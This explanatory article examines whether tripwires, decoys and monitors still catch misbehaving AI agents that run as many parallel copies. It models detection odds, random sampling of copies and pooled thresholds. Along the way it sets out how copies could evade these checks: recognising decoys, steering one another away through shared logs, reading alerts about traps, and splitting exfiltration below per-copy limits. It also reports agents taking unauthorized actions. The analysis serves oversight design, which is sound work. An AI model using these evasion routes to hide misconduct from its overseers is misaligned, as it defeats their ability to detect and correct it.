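# Whether tripwires still catch AI systems that run many copies in parallel

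## Tripwires, decoys and AI systems that run as many copies

In AI safety, a tripwire is a planted object or preset condition that raises an alarm or stops an AI system when the system touches the object or meets the condition. One example is a fake password left in a file. Nobody has a reason to use it, so if an AI system tries to log in with it, the people in charge learn that the system has sought access it wasn't given. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he had in mind one powerful machine in a laboratory, closely watched by its makers.

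AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with little supervision, often run as many copies at once. A developer can start hundreds or thousands of copies of the same model, give each its own task and let some read what others have written. Whether tripwires still catch misconduct in this setting became a practical question in 2026, when OpenAI and other developers disclosed that agents had taken actions nobody had authorized. The answer depends on how many decoys a developer needs and how fast staff must respond to an alarm, and both may change once copies can pass information to each other.

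### Decoys before AI

In computing, the word goes back at least to security software from 1992. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) describes a program that Unix administrators could run every day to check whether anyone had altered their files. The program computed a short fingerprint from the contents of each file and stored it in a database. On the next run it computed the fingerprints again, and a mismatch meant that a file had changed. A footnote in the paper traces the name to a simpler device, a "trap file" that no honest user has any reason to open. Unix records when each file was last accessed, so an administrator can tell from the trap file's access time that a snooper has opened it.

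Some of their worries apply to AI almost unchanged. Most files are supposed to change, and a report that lists every change makes the few that matter hard to find. An intruder who can edit the fingerprint database can defeat the whole check, so they favored keeping the database on read-only media.

By then a trap file had already helped to catch an intruder, who broke into the computers of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California in August 1986. The staff decided to watch him instead of shutting him out. Stoll (1988) reports in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* that the intruder seldom stayed connected for more than a few minutes, which was too short for telephone technicians in Germany to trace the call to a single line. So the laboratory wrote fake memos about research for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defense program, and put alarms on them. The intruder set off an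 alarm when he found the memos, and he spent more than an hour reading them, which gave the technicians time to finish the trace.

Cheswick told a similar story from AT&T Bell Laboratories in *An Evening with Berferd*. When an intruder tried to get the password file of the company's internet gateway in January 1991, Cheswick sent him a fake one and then watched him for months inside a closed-off part of the system. Security staff came to call this kind of fake machine a honeypot.

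A honeytoken is a decoy that is not a computer, such as a fake account or document. The term dates from February 2003, when Augusto Paes de Barros suggested on a mailing list that such items could serve the same purpose as decoy computers. In *HoneyTokens*, Spitzner (2003) passed the message on to other specialists and added his own argument for decoys. He wrote that an organization might face 5,000 security alerts a day, while a honeypot in the same place might produce five or ten. These figures were illustrative, but the reasoning is sound. If nobody has a legitimate reason to use an object, almost any contact with it is worth investigating.

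A longer article that Symantec (2003) published the same year gives the example of a hospital. Hundreds of staff can open patient records, and specifying exactly who may read which ones is laborious and produces many false alerts. The hospital can instead add a fake record under the name John F. Kennedy and see who opens it, which costs almost nothing. Opening the record does not prove malice, since the employee may be confused or curious, and the article recommends using other tools to determine intent. It also suggests planting a different fake login in each executive's email, so that the login an intruder tries reveals whose email he has been reading. A developer could likewise give each copy of an AI system a different fake login, to tell which copy had used one.

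Decoys can also cover a whole region of a network. Fachkha (2016), in *Security Monitoring of the Cyber Space*, describes sensors that listen on internet addresses no machine uses. Any traffic to such an address is suspicious, although misconfigured equipment causes some of it. Two address blocks of equal size record different traffic if they are in different places, so additional decoys are not necessarily useful. Honeypots carry a further risk because they have to respond to the intruder, who may notice the trap and then leave or feed it irrelevant information. In AI systems, the ability to tell a decoy or a test from the real thing before interacting with it is called trap recognition.

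### Bostrom's tripwire and the early objections

Bostrom defined a tripwire as a mechanism that runs diagnostic tests on an AI system, possibly without its knowledge, and shuts it down if they find signs of dangerous activity. A summary of his chapter on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website describes three kinds. Behavioral tripwires surround a confined system with detectors that respond to attempts to break out. Ability tripwires regularly test the system's skills and halt the project if they improve too fast or approach a dangerous level. Content tripwires monitor the system's internal processing for signs such as a change in how it represents its goals. Decoys are behavioral tripwires. Bostrom's example was a fake Ethernet port that looks like an internet connection and triggers the shutdown if the system uses it.

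Automatic shutdown sets this kind of tripwire apart from most decoys in computer security, which only alert someone. *Tripwire* (plex and Dakara, 2024), an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, includes the shutdown in its definition. A broader usage also covers devices that raise an alarm and leave people to stop the system. The difference matters a good deal when there are a thousand copies to stop.

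Bostrom doubted that any tripwire designed by humans could contain a full superintelligence, and recommended tripwires mainly as an extra safeguard during development. He added that their value depends on what the project does after one fires. A tripwire doesn't make the project safer if impatient managers switch the system back on, or adjust it just enough to keep the tripwire from firing again.

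Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) took both problems further in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. An AI with full control over its hardware might bypass or remove its tripwires, so they proposed security boundaries inside the system to keep the AI from disabling the tripwires or learning what they were. They also feared that developers would ignore or switch off tripwires that seemed to fire for no reason. They distinguished semantic tripwires, which refer to the content of an AI's thoughts or plans, from technical ones, which refer only to facts about its execution, such as code running where it should not. They advised working on technical tripwires first because nobody yet knew what the algorithms of an advanced AI would look like. A planted password is a technical tripwire in this sense, and a large part of its appeal is that it works without any understanding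 of what goes on inside the model.

*Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, raises a different kind of objection, that tripwires and other limits on what an AI can do may only delay the problem because a less careful developer can overtake the careful one. The post adds that this objection may not hold, since a controlled AI might still be nearly as useful as an unrestricted one, or might help bring about a more stable situation. The objection concerns strategy between developers and does not address whether a tripwire detects what it should.

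*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offers a proof that no checker can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Suppose such a checker existed. Take any program T and build a new one that runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general method can do that. The proof does not rule out useful tripwires, because a tripwire only reports that a particular event has happened and can be useful even if it misses some of what goes wrong. The paper also leaves room for approximate methods that accept a small rate of error.

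### Thresholds, canary strings and monitors

Several other things go by similar names. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses "tripwire" for a level of ability at which a developer must either have stronger protections in place or delay development or release. One of his candidates is the ability to guide a nonexpert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. This use descends from Bostrom's ability tripwires, but it involves no decoy or misconduct, so even a perfectly obedient model can cross the threshold. Karnofsky also asks what would follow if a system with an expert's skills ran at scale for many users. Running many copies affects the damage but not the detection, because testing one copy is enough to find out what the model can do.

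A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that the makers of an AI test insert into their documents. Developers can use it to filter those documents out of training data, and a model that reproduces the string has probably trained on them. It is different from a canary token, which is a honeytoken and reacts to what an agent is doing now.

General monitors are harder to distinguish from tripwires, because they look for the same misconduct. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, described a system in which one of OpenAI's models reviews the tool use and internal reasoning of the company's internal coding agents and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. Such a monitor can detect misconduct that never involves a decoy, but it also has to judge a large amount of ordinary activity. This one reviewed sessions only after they had ended, whereas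 a decoy can raise the alarm during a session. Monitoring also takes more computing than a decoy such as a fake password, which needs almost none. OpenAI's safety monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing it needs during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Decoys for AI can also be placed outside a developer's own network. A LessWrong post, *we need a lot more rogue agent honeypots*, proposes offering products or services that would be valuable to an agent operating covertly on its own but nearly useless to a business. A customer for such an offer would be an early warning that such agents exist.

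### Copies and what they share

A copy is one running instance of a model. All copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds. Each copy has its own task and its own working memory, which is the text it has read and written so far. Two copies can behave differently because their tasks differ and because language models usually generate text partly at random.

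Early writers on containment came close to describing this situation. Babcock and colleagues expected an advanced AI to need many connected machines, and noted that existing tools for confining software were not built for that. They imagined a trusted enforcement program on every machine, next to the untrusted AI process. But this was still one AI spread across a data center. A thousand copies with separate tasks differ because each can misbehave, or stop misbehaving, without the others.

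Copies vary in how much they share. At one extreme, each works in a sealed environment and nothing it writes reaches another copy. Even then, they all have the same training, so if the training data included public descriptions of a type of decoy, every copy starts with that information.

More often, copies leave traces in shared storage, such as a code repository, a folder of logs or a list of open tasks. One copy writes a note and another finds it an hour later. Any place where one copy can leave information for another to read is a shared channel, even if the developer didn't intend it for communication.

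Copies can also exchange live messages, either directly or through a coordinating agent that assigns work. Information then moves between them in seconds, and one copy can ask another for something specific instead of relying on whatever information it happens to find.

### One planted password

Suppose a company runs 200 copies of a coding agent on its internal software and puts a fake database password in a configuration file as a decoy. No program uses the password, and the database server alerts the security team whenever anyone tries it. At 10:00 one copy, stuck on its task, begins to search the company's files for passwords it has no permission to use. At 10:12 it tries the fake one, which counts as a hit. The time from the first misconduct to the alarm is the detection latency, here 12 minutes. The security team reads the alert, decides it is genuine and has all 200 copies stopped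 by 10:40. The time from the alarm until the last copy stops, including copies that never touched the decoy, is the response latency, here 28 minutes.

If the copy had found a real password first and used that, the decoy would not have triggered an alert, and the result would have been a miss. A misbehaving copy's hit probability is the chance that it sets off a tripwire during its run. A false alarm is an alert set off by a copy that is doing what it should, for example because an engineer asked it to check whether any old passwords in the configuration files still work. If each of the company's 200 copies set off a false alarm once in a hundred days, the company would get two a day. A decoy that rarely causes false alarms with one agent can cause them often with many, and Babcock and colleagues expected frequent false alarms to make developers switch tripwires off.

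If the copies share information, then after the failed login the copy may write in a common log that the password in the configuration file does not work. This is an ordinary, helpful note, but it steers every later copy that reads it away from the decoy, without any plot among the copies.

### Two opposed expectations

Running many copies may make misconduct easier to catch. A tripwire has to fire only once, so even if any single copy would probably miss a decoy, at least one of several hundred is likely to take it, as long as they choose independently. It is also hard to be careful when searching on a large scale. In the Symantec article, a thief who copies an entire database takes the fake card numbers along with the real ones, because nothing distinguishes them. Many agents searching a company's files for passwords are in much the same position.

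The stronger part of this argument is that misconduct by one copy of a model is evidence about all of them, because they have the same weights. A company that catches one employee stealing learns little about the rest of its staff. Engineers can also put the model back into the same situation to see how often it repeats the misconduct, and they can act on every copy together. In 2026 OpenAI reported doing so with an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. After finding unwanted behavior during monitored use, the company paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under continued monitoring. OpenAI's account didn't involve a decoy, but an alarm from a decoy could lead to the same steps. Messages and notes between copies may also help investigators, because they leave a record.

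The shared weights are also a reason to expect the opposite. If one copy recognizes a decoy, or tends to search in a way that misses it, the others probably will too. Dependence between copies is the degree to which they avoid or touch the same tripwires because they reason alike or share information. When dependence is strong, the five-hundredth copy adds almost nothing to the chance that any of them touches a tripwire.

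Many copies can also divide misconduct into pieces too small to notice. Per-copy monitoring, which judges each copy separately, may reveal nothing wrong, and only pooled monitoring, which judges the copies' combined activity, has a chance of detecting the whole. Stoll's intruder was one man attacking many machines, but his case gives some idea of how this looks to defenders. He tried about 450 computers over ten months and got into more than 30, yet only five sites contacted the Berkeley laboratory to report an attempted break-in. The laboratory understood the campaign because it could see his traffic to all the other sites.

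He also watched for signs that he had been discovered. He checked who was logged in, disconnected if he saw a system manager, and searched the laboratory's email for any mention of himself. The staff had to discuss him by telephone, and planted false messages to reassure him. AI agents that work inside a company's systems may also be able to learn about decoys if alerts and discussions about them are stored where the agents can read them. If the copies share a channel, one that finds such a message can pass it to the rest.

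Responding quickly enough is also difficult. In the planted-password example, the other 199 copies kept running for 28 minutes after the alarm and did about 93 hours of agent work in total. Staff could shorten this delay with an automatic shutdown, but then every false alarm would halt all 200 copies. The more a company relies on its agents, the more a halt disrupts its work, and the more tempted staff are to restart quickly or to stop only the copy that touched the decoy.

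The two expectations conflict most sharply over how similar the copies are. As copies become more alike, an alarm from one is better evidence about the rest, but there are fewer independent chances of getting an alarm. Experiments are needed to determine how alike copies of a model are when they come across a decoy.

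## How many decoys are needed when copies think alike

We can use probability theory to calculate how much the similarity between copies matters, but not how similar they are. The calculation starts with one copy that looks for passwords it has no permission to use.

### One copy and one set of decoys

Suppose a company's files hold m real passwords and k decoys, and a misbehaving copy tries one at random. It hits a decoy with probability k/(m + k). With 95 real passwords and 5 decoys, the chance is 5%.

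A copy that tries more passwords runs a greater risk. Let s be the number of different passwords it tries, and let C(m, s) stand for the number of ways to choose s things out of m. The copy could make C(m + k, s) different selections, all equally likely, and C(m, s) of them contain no decoy. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − C(m, s) / C(m + k, s)

If a copy tries 10 passwords at random from a set of 95 real ones and 5 decoys, it has about a 42% chance of hitting at least one decoy. It would have to try 45 of the 100 for that chance to exceed 95%.

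The number of decoys the company needs depends mostly on how many passwords the copy tries. The company would have to plant 855 decoys among its 95 real passwords to have a 90% chance of catching a copy that tries only one. If the copy tries ten, 24 decoys are enough for the same chance.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) applies the single-touch formula to AI agents that hold passwords and access keys in the same working memory as outside text, such as web pages. An attacker can hide instructions in that text to make the agent reveal a key. The paper multiplies k/(m + k) by the chance that a leaked decoy is detected. If the detector misses a tenth of leaked decoys, the 5% in the example falls to 4.5%. Adding decoys doesn't lower that miss rate, because only one key leaks and there is only one chance to detect it.

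Both formulas assume that the copy can't tell a decoy from a real key. Chauhan and Revankar generate decoys whose characters follow the same patterns as real keys, since a wrong prefix or length would expose a decoy. But if the agent's working memory shows which key opens the database, an attacker can use that key directly, and the chance of using a decoy drops to about zero, however many there are and however well they imitate real keys. In their prototype, the software that runs the agent's tools looks up real keys in a separate table, so the text the model reads never labels one as real. They treat any setup that does reveal the real key as a deployment error outside their model. Such errors may be hard to avoid, because an agent often has to know which key belongs to which tool.

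Decoys also work less well when copies can partly recognize them. If a copy is only a tenth as likely to try a given decoy as a given real password, the five decoys together attract half as many tries as one real password. The chance of hitting a decoy then falls to about 0.5% for one try and 5% for ten. The company would need 50 decoys to restore the original odds.

In *Optimally Blending Honeypots into Production Networks*, Zaman, Tao and colleagues (2024) assign each machine its own probability that an attacker takes it for a honeypot and avoids it. They mix honeypots in with working computers because attackers easily recognize honeypots that stand apart. Finding the best arrangement under a fixed budget is NP-hard, meaning no known fast method solves every case exactly, but they give a fast method that comes close. Their method needs the avoidance probabilities as an input, so a developer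 of AI agents would have to measure them for its own model, and again after each round of training.

### Copies that choose independently

Now let N copies misbehave. Each has hit probability p and chooses without regard to the others. One copy misses with probability 1 − p, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one hits is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, the company has a 63% chance of at least one hit from 100 copies, a 95% chance from about 300, and a chance above 99.9% from 1,000. This arithmetic is the basis for the hope that misconduct becomes easier to catch as the number of copies grows.

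But N counts only the copies that misbehave. If 1,000 copies are running and ten of them search for passwords, the chance of a hit is under 10%.

Watching for longer can make up for having few decoys. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) models dishonest employees at organizations such as power companies, who touch each decoy at a steady average rate λ. The chance that an employee touches none of n decoys during a time T is e^(−nλT), which depends only on the product of the three numbers. In one example, a dishonest employee touches each decoy at a rate of 0.5 a week, and the company waits for two touches before it accuses anyone. It can reach 99% detection with six decoys in two weeks, three in four weeks or two in six weeks. If AI copies acted independently, the number of copies would be a fourth factor in the product.

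Honest users touch decoys too, and the same multiplication applies to them. In that example, honest employees found each decoy only a fifth as often as dishonest ones, yet the company still had about a 30% chance of accusing an honest employee. Waiting for a third touch lowered the two-week probability from 32% to 19% but required eight decoys instead of six. Under some other assumptions, the extra decoys produced more false accusations than the stricter rule prevented.

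In Mehrani and colleagues' model, the best number of decoys depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted. When they weighted the damage from dishonest employees ten times as heavily as false accusations, the best plan in this example used ten decoys, the most they considered. With the weights reversed, it used one. Decoys beyond the number needed for 99% detection still helped somewhat because they shortened the time to detection. Going from six to ten cut the average from 3.8 days to 2.5. The rates in this example are illustrative, and Mehrani and colleagues say that anyone using the model should check its assumptions of steady rates and independence against observed behavior.

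### Copies that miss the same decoy

Suppose that, with probability q, a decoy has a flaw that every copy recognizes, perhaps because the training data described decoys of that type. No copy then touches it. If the decoy doesn't have the flaw, the copies choose independently as before, so the overall chance of detection is

(1 − q) × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as the number of copies grows, but the product cannot exceed 1 − q. If q is 30% and p is 1%, the company has a 44% chance of detection with 100 copies and a 70% chance with either 1,000 or a million.

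Engineers know this problem from backup equipment. A second pump doesn't help if a flood stops both. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen define such events as multiple failures with a shared cause and warn that they can undo the benefit of redundancy.

A company can raise the ceiling on detection by adding a different kind of decoy, but not by adding more of the same kind. If copies recognize fake passwords in 30% of cases, the ceiling is 70%, and fifty more fake passwords with the same flaw would leave it there. If the copies also recognize fake customer records in 30% of cases, independently of the passwords, they recognize both in only 9% of cases, so using both kinds raises the ceiling to 91%.

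Recognition by all copies or by none is an extreme case. More often, some situations make a decoy fairly easy to spot and others make it hard. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general theory for NASA, where engineers were considering running several separately written versions of a program and having them vote on the answer. They prove that versions fail independently only if practically every input would cause the same proportion of all possible versions to fail. They illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, not 25%. The coins are dependent because they share the condition, even though neither influences the other.

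AI copies that meet the same decoy share the same situation, so their responses would be statistically dependent even if they never communicated. In one calculation by Eckhardt and Lee, each version of a program failed on average twice in 10,000 runs. Majority voting among five versions would have cut the failure rate more than 100,000-fold if failures were independent, but only about 100-fold with shared difficulties. The size of this gap is only illustrative, because they had almost no data on real programs and chose the spread of difficulty themselves. Their voting system fails only when a majority of versions fail, and in their model adding versions can sometimes make it worse. A tripwire needs just one copy to touch it, so extra misbehaving copies never lower the chance of a hit, though they may add very little to it.

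A common tool for such calculations is the beta-binomial distribution, which Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, proposed for programs that fail together. It treats the hit probability as a random number that varies from one situation to the next, while all copies in the same situation share it. The random number follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two quantities fix the curve: the average hit probability p and the correlation ρ between any two copies, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always do the same thing. In the form given by *Markov counting models for correlated binary responses* (2013), the chance that all N copies miss is a product of N factors,

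(1 − p + ja) / (1 + ja), for j = 0, 1, 2, … , N − 1

where a = ρ/(1 − ρ). Setting ρ to 0 gives back (1 − p)^N.

If the average hit probability is 1% and the correlation is 0.1, then a is 1/9. Once one copy has hit the decoy, the chance that any given other copy hits it too is about 11% instead of 1%, even though a correlation of 0.1 sounds weak.

Each factor in the product is the chance that the next copy misses, given that all the earlier ones missed. The first copy has a 1% chance of a hit. If 100 copies have missed, the decoy is probably one that this model tends to avoid, so the next copy's chance of a hit falls to 0.08%. After 1,000 misses, it is 0.009%. Multiplying the factors gives a detection chance of about 20% for 100 copies and 35% for 1,000, compared with 63% and over 99.9% if the copies were independent. The table gives the chance of at least one hit for several correlations,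 always with an average hit probability of 1%.

| Correlation between copies | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 9.2% | 50.2% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.8% | 20.5% | 35.0% | 47.1% |
| 0.3 | 4.2% | 8.9% | 13.7% | 18.2% |

With ten copies the correlation makes only a modest difference. With 1,000 it matters more than anything else in the calculation.

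Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why the lower rows rise so slowly. They studied how often language models solve mathematics problems when allowed many attempts. On any single problem, the chance that all N attempts fail shrinks exponentially, as (1 − p)^N. Averaged over 128 problems, it shrank only as a power of N, because on a few problems the model had almost no chance of success on any attempt. They prove that the average follows a power law exactly when enough problems have success chances near zero, and that the concentration of problems near zero sets the exponent.

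For the beta distribution, the exponent equals p(1 − ρ)/ρ, which is 0.09 in the worked example. Using ten times as many copies then removes less than a fifth of the remaining misses, and the company would need more than a quadrillion copies to reach 95%. Repeated attempts by one model are in effect attempts by copies of it, so the results of Schaeffer and colleagues give some reason to expect a wide spread with decoys too, though only experiments with decoys can establish this.

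The weak point of the calculation is the beta curve itself. *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020) calls its use a critical assumption that nobody can verify, and Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, show that it follows from a strong assumption about how the copies' behavior is correlated. Other curves with the same average and the same correlation can give completely different answers:

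- In 91% of situations every copy recognizes the decoy, and in the rest each copy has an 11% chance of a hit. The chance of detection is 9% with 100 copies and still 9% with 1,000.
- In one situation in a thousand every copy is certain to touch the decoy, and otherwise each has an independent chance of 0.9%. The chance of detection is 60% with 100 copies and over 99.9% with 1,000.

Both cases have an average hit probability of 1% and a correlation of 0.1. Eckhardt and Lee doubted for a similar reason that one correlation number could describe how programs fail together. A developer who wants to know how well its tripwires work needs to estimate how often the hit probability is close to zero for every copy. Testing one decoy on 1,000 copies would not provide that estimate, and testing 50 different decoys on 20 copies each would be more informative for the same effort.

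### Checking a random sample of copies

Developers can also examine what some copies did, without waiting for one to touch a decoy. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have long faced a similar task. They visit nuclear plants that hold thousands of containers of uranium or plutonium and have to find out whether any material is missing without opening every container.

Suppose that d out of N copies have misbehaved and the developer examines n of them, picked at random. Each misbehaving copy escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all d escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. If the developer accepts a chance β of missing them all, solving for n gives the rule in a manual from the IAEA (1982):

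n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

One of the manual's examples is a plant with 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kilograms of uranium. Someone who wants to take 1,500 kilograms has to empty 75 of them. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 75, inspectors need to check 470 containers, about 4% of the total.

With 1,000 AI copies and the same 95% target, the developer has to check about 260 copies if ten misbehaved, 950 if only one did, and 30 if a hundred did. The rule is an approximation, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact calculation saves at most three checks in any case relevant to nuclear inspection.

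Random inspection has a major advantage over decoys because it doesn't require the copies to act independently. A decoy works only if a copy chooses to take it, and if one copy passes it up, the others may too. In an inspection, the developer chooses at random which copies to review, so the formula holds even if the ten misbehaving copies acted alike or planned together. But the selection must be random across all copies. Reviewing every copy in one team and none in another could miss misconduct that clusters in teams. Plant inspectors face a similar problem, and NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual on checking shipments, has a separate rule, based on the beta-binomial distribution, for pests that occur in clusters.

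The method also works when the misconduct is spread over several groups. The IAEA manual divides a plant's stock into groups of similar items and sets the sample in each group as if a thief would take the full amount from that group alone. In one example, the thief takes the 1,500 kilograms from five groups. The inspectors have a 30% chance of missing the theft in each of the two largest groups, but only a 4.4% chance of missing it in all five. A developer could treat teams of copies in the same way.

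The formula assumes that reviewers always recognize misconduct when they check a misbehaving copy. If they recognize it only half the time, the developer has to check about 520 copies instead of 260 to find one of ten misbehaving copies. At that rate, if only one copy misbehaves, checking all 1,000 gives at most a 50% chance of catching it. If a type of misconduct looks innocent to the reviewers in every copy, the chance of detection is again capped at 1 − q, where q is now the chance that the reviewers are fooled.

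The nuclear rule also assumes that every container in a group holds the same amount of material, as Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) point out in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*. Copies of an AI system can differ far more than containers do, because one may have access to customer records while another only formats reports. A developer should therefore examine the copies with the most dangerous access every time and sample from the others.

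### Touches per unit of harm

In the nuclear formula, d is the amount the thief wants divided by the amount in each container, so it measures how many separate acts a given harm requires. A thief who takes only a fifth of the uranium from each container has to tamper with 375 containers instead of 75. Inspectors then need to check only 96 containers instead of 470, if their instruments can detect the smaller loss.

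Decoys are more likely to catch an attacker that needs a larger share of the real targets. If a copy needs one real password, it has a 95% chance of finding one before it touches any of the five decoys. If it needs ten, the chance is 58%, and if it needs 45, it is below 5%. In the simulated network attacks in *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (2023), the attacker had an 82% chance of compromising at least one sensitive machine but a 41% chance of compromising all three. Adding two honeypots to a network of ten machines cut the chance of finding and exploiting every vulnerable machine from 77% to 34%.

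How copies organize a search affects the chance of an alarm and the amount of harm together. Suppose ten copies each try ten of the 100 passwords:

| How the ten copies search | Chance of touching a decoy | Real passwords tried, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All try the same ten | 42% | 9.5 |
| Each picks ten independently | 99.5% | 62 |
| They divide the list among them | 100% | 95 |

Copies that repeat the same search are the least likely to set off an alarm, but they also reach the fewest real passwords. If they divide the list instead, they are certain to set one off, and they will have tried every password on it by the time they finish.

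The company cares about how many real passwords the copies reach before the first alarm. If nothing distinguishes the decoys from the real passwords, the copies find new passwords in random order however they search. With m real passwords and k decoys, they reach an average of m/(k + 1) real ones before the first decoy, provided they search for long enough. For 95 real passwords and 5 decoys, that average is about 16, regardless of the number of copies. If staff dismiss the first two hits as mistakes and act on the third, it rises to about 48. The company would need 94 decoys to reduce the average before the first hit to one real password.

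Coordination does make the search faster. *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination* (Fraigniaud and Korman, 2015) compares searchers who look for an object hidden in a row of boxes. A hundred who split the boxes evenly find it 100 times as fast as one. If they can't coordinate and an adversary hides the object, they can be at most about 25 times as fast. *Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure* (Korman and Rodeh, 2016) puts the figure at about 34 times if the object is in a random box. Uncoordinated searchers lose time opening boxes that others have already opened. These repeats give the defender no new chance of a hit, so coordination gets the copies through the passwords sooner but leaves the average of 16 passwords unchanged.

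The average treats all real passwords as equally harmful if misused, but a few matter much more than the rest. Zaman and colleagues therefore count the defender's loss as the total value of the working computers an attacker breaks into before honeypots have exposed all of the attacker's new methods. A decoy that the attacker would try only after the most valuable machines prevents little of that loss. For a company with AI agents, five decoys next to its most sensitive passwords may prevent more harm than fifty scattered through old project folders.

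Copies that share what they find can do more harm for each time one of them risks touching a decoy. Suppose one copy tries a single password, finds that it works and records it in a shared log, and 999 others then use it to open files they have no permission to read. The company gets only one 5% chance of an alarm for 1,000 acts of misconduct. If each copy had searched for its own password independently, at least one would almost certainly have set off an alarm.

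## Detecting small misconduct spread over many copies

Unlike decoys, which a copy either touches or doesn't, many tripwires are thresholds that raise an alarm when a copy makes too many requests in an hour, moves too much data or has too many failed logins. Ordinary work varies, so a developer has to set each limit well above the usual level. Each copy in a group can then stay under every limit while the group's total is large, much as attackers spread password guesses over thousands of computers. This can happen without a plan if training gives the model a slight tendency to overstep.

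### One threshold per copy or one for the whole group

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and the amount of data each sends to outside servers per day is normally distributed, with an average of 200 megabytes and a standard deviation of 20 megabytes. The company accepts a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per copy per day. Daily amounts are more than 3.09 standard deviations above the average 0.1% of the time, so the company sets the alarm threshold at 262 megabytes.

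Now every copy starts sending 2 extra megabytes of confidential data a day, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. The chance that a given copy crosses the threshold rises from 0.10% to 0.14%. The company gets about 1.4 alarms a day instead of one, an increase nobody would notice, while the copies together send out 2 extra gigabytes a day.

A pooled test compares the total for all copies with the usual total. The extra data adds up to 2,000 megabytes. The random variation partly cancels, because some copies are above their average on a day when others are below it. If the copies vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is only √N times that of one copy, or 632 megabytes for 1,000 copies. The extra data therefore shifts the total by 3.16 standard deviations, although it shifts each copy by only 0.1. In general, a shift of δ standard deviations per copy becomes δ√N for the group,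 and a pooled test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% fires with probability

Φ(δ√N − 3.09)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. For δ = 0.1, this gives 2% with 100 copies, 53% with 1,000, 92% with 2,000 and 99.9% with 4,000.

The pooled test also causes fewer false alarms. The company runs it once a day, so a 0.1% false-alarm rate means about one every three years, while the per-copy thresholds cause one a day. But a pooled alarm doesn't identify the copies responsible. Staff may have to examine all 1,000, and in this example they would find only a tiny excess in each.

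### The square-root law

The same formula gives how much misconduct a pooled test is likely to miss. The chance of an alarm depends on the total excess divided by σ√N, where σ is the standard deviation for one copy and N is the number of copies. To keep that chance constant as N grows, the total excess can grow only in proportion to √N, so the excess per copy must shrink. The table compares this shrinking excess with a fixed excess of 2 megabytes per copy. Per-copy thresholds respond to the fixed excess equally weakly however many copies are running.

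| Copies | Daily total at 2 MB per copy | Daily total with a 10% chance of a pooled alarm | The same, per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 GB | 1.1 GB | 1.1 MB |
| 10,000 | 20 GB | 3.6 GB | 0.36 MB |
| 100,000 | 200 GB | 11 GB | 0.11 MB |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 GB | 36 GB | 0.036 MB |

The rule also applies over time if the variation is independent from day to day. If the company pools 100 days of data from 1,000 copies, a total of about 11 gigabytes over the whole period has a 10% chance of triggering an alarm. That total is not 100 times the daily figure.

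The rule comes from research on steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking files. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker imagined a criminal who spreads secret data over many of the photographs on his computer. Investigators have a detector that makes too many errors on single photographs, so they combine its results for the whole collection. Ker analyzed three ways to do this. Investigators could count the photographs with a positive reading, average the readings, or estimate how many photographs contain data and how much. With each method, the amount of data that can stay hidden grows as the square root of the number of photographs, provided the detector's errors are not too extreme. Researchers call this the square-root law.

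Ker tested the idea with tens of millions of detection runs on a set of 14,000 photographs. When the hidden data took up 0.1% of the available space, pooling 100 photographs was useless, pooling 1,000 was unreliable, and pooling 4,000 was much more reliable.

The condition about extreme errors matters for AI agents because a copy that normally sends 200 megabytes may occasionally have a good reason to send 200 gigabytes, and one such copy can dominate the total. Ker's detector had errors so extreme that their variance was infinite. When investigators average readings like these, the hidden amount can grow roughly as N^0.62 instead of N^0.5. A company can avoid this by counting how many copies are above their usual level, because a huge excess then counts no more than a small one. But this also means the count barely responds when a few copies send a great deal.

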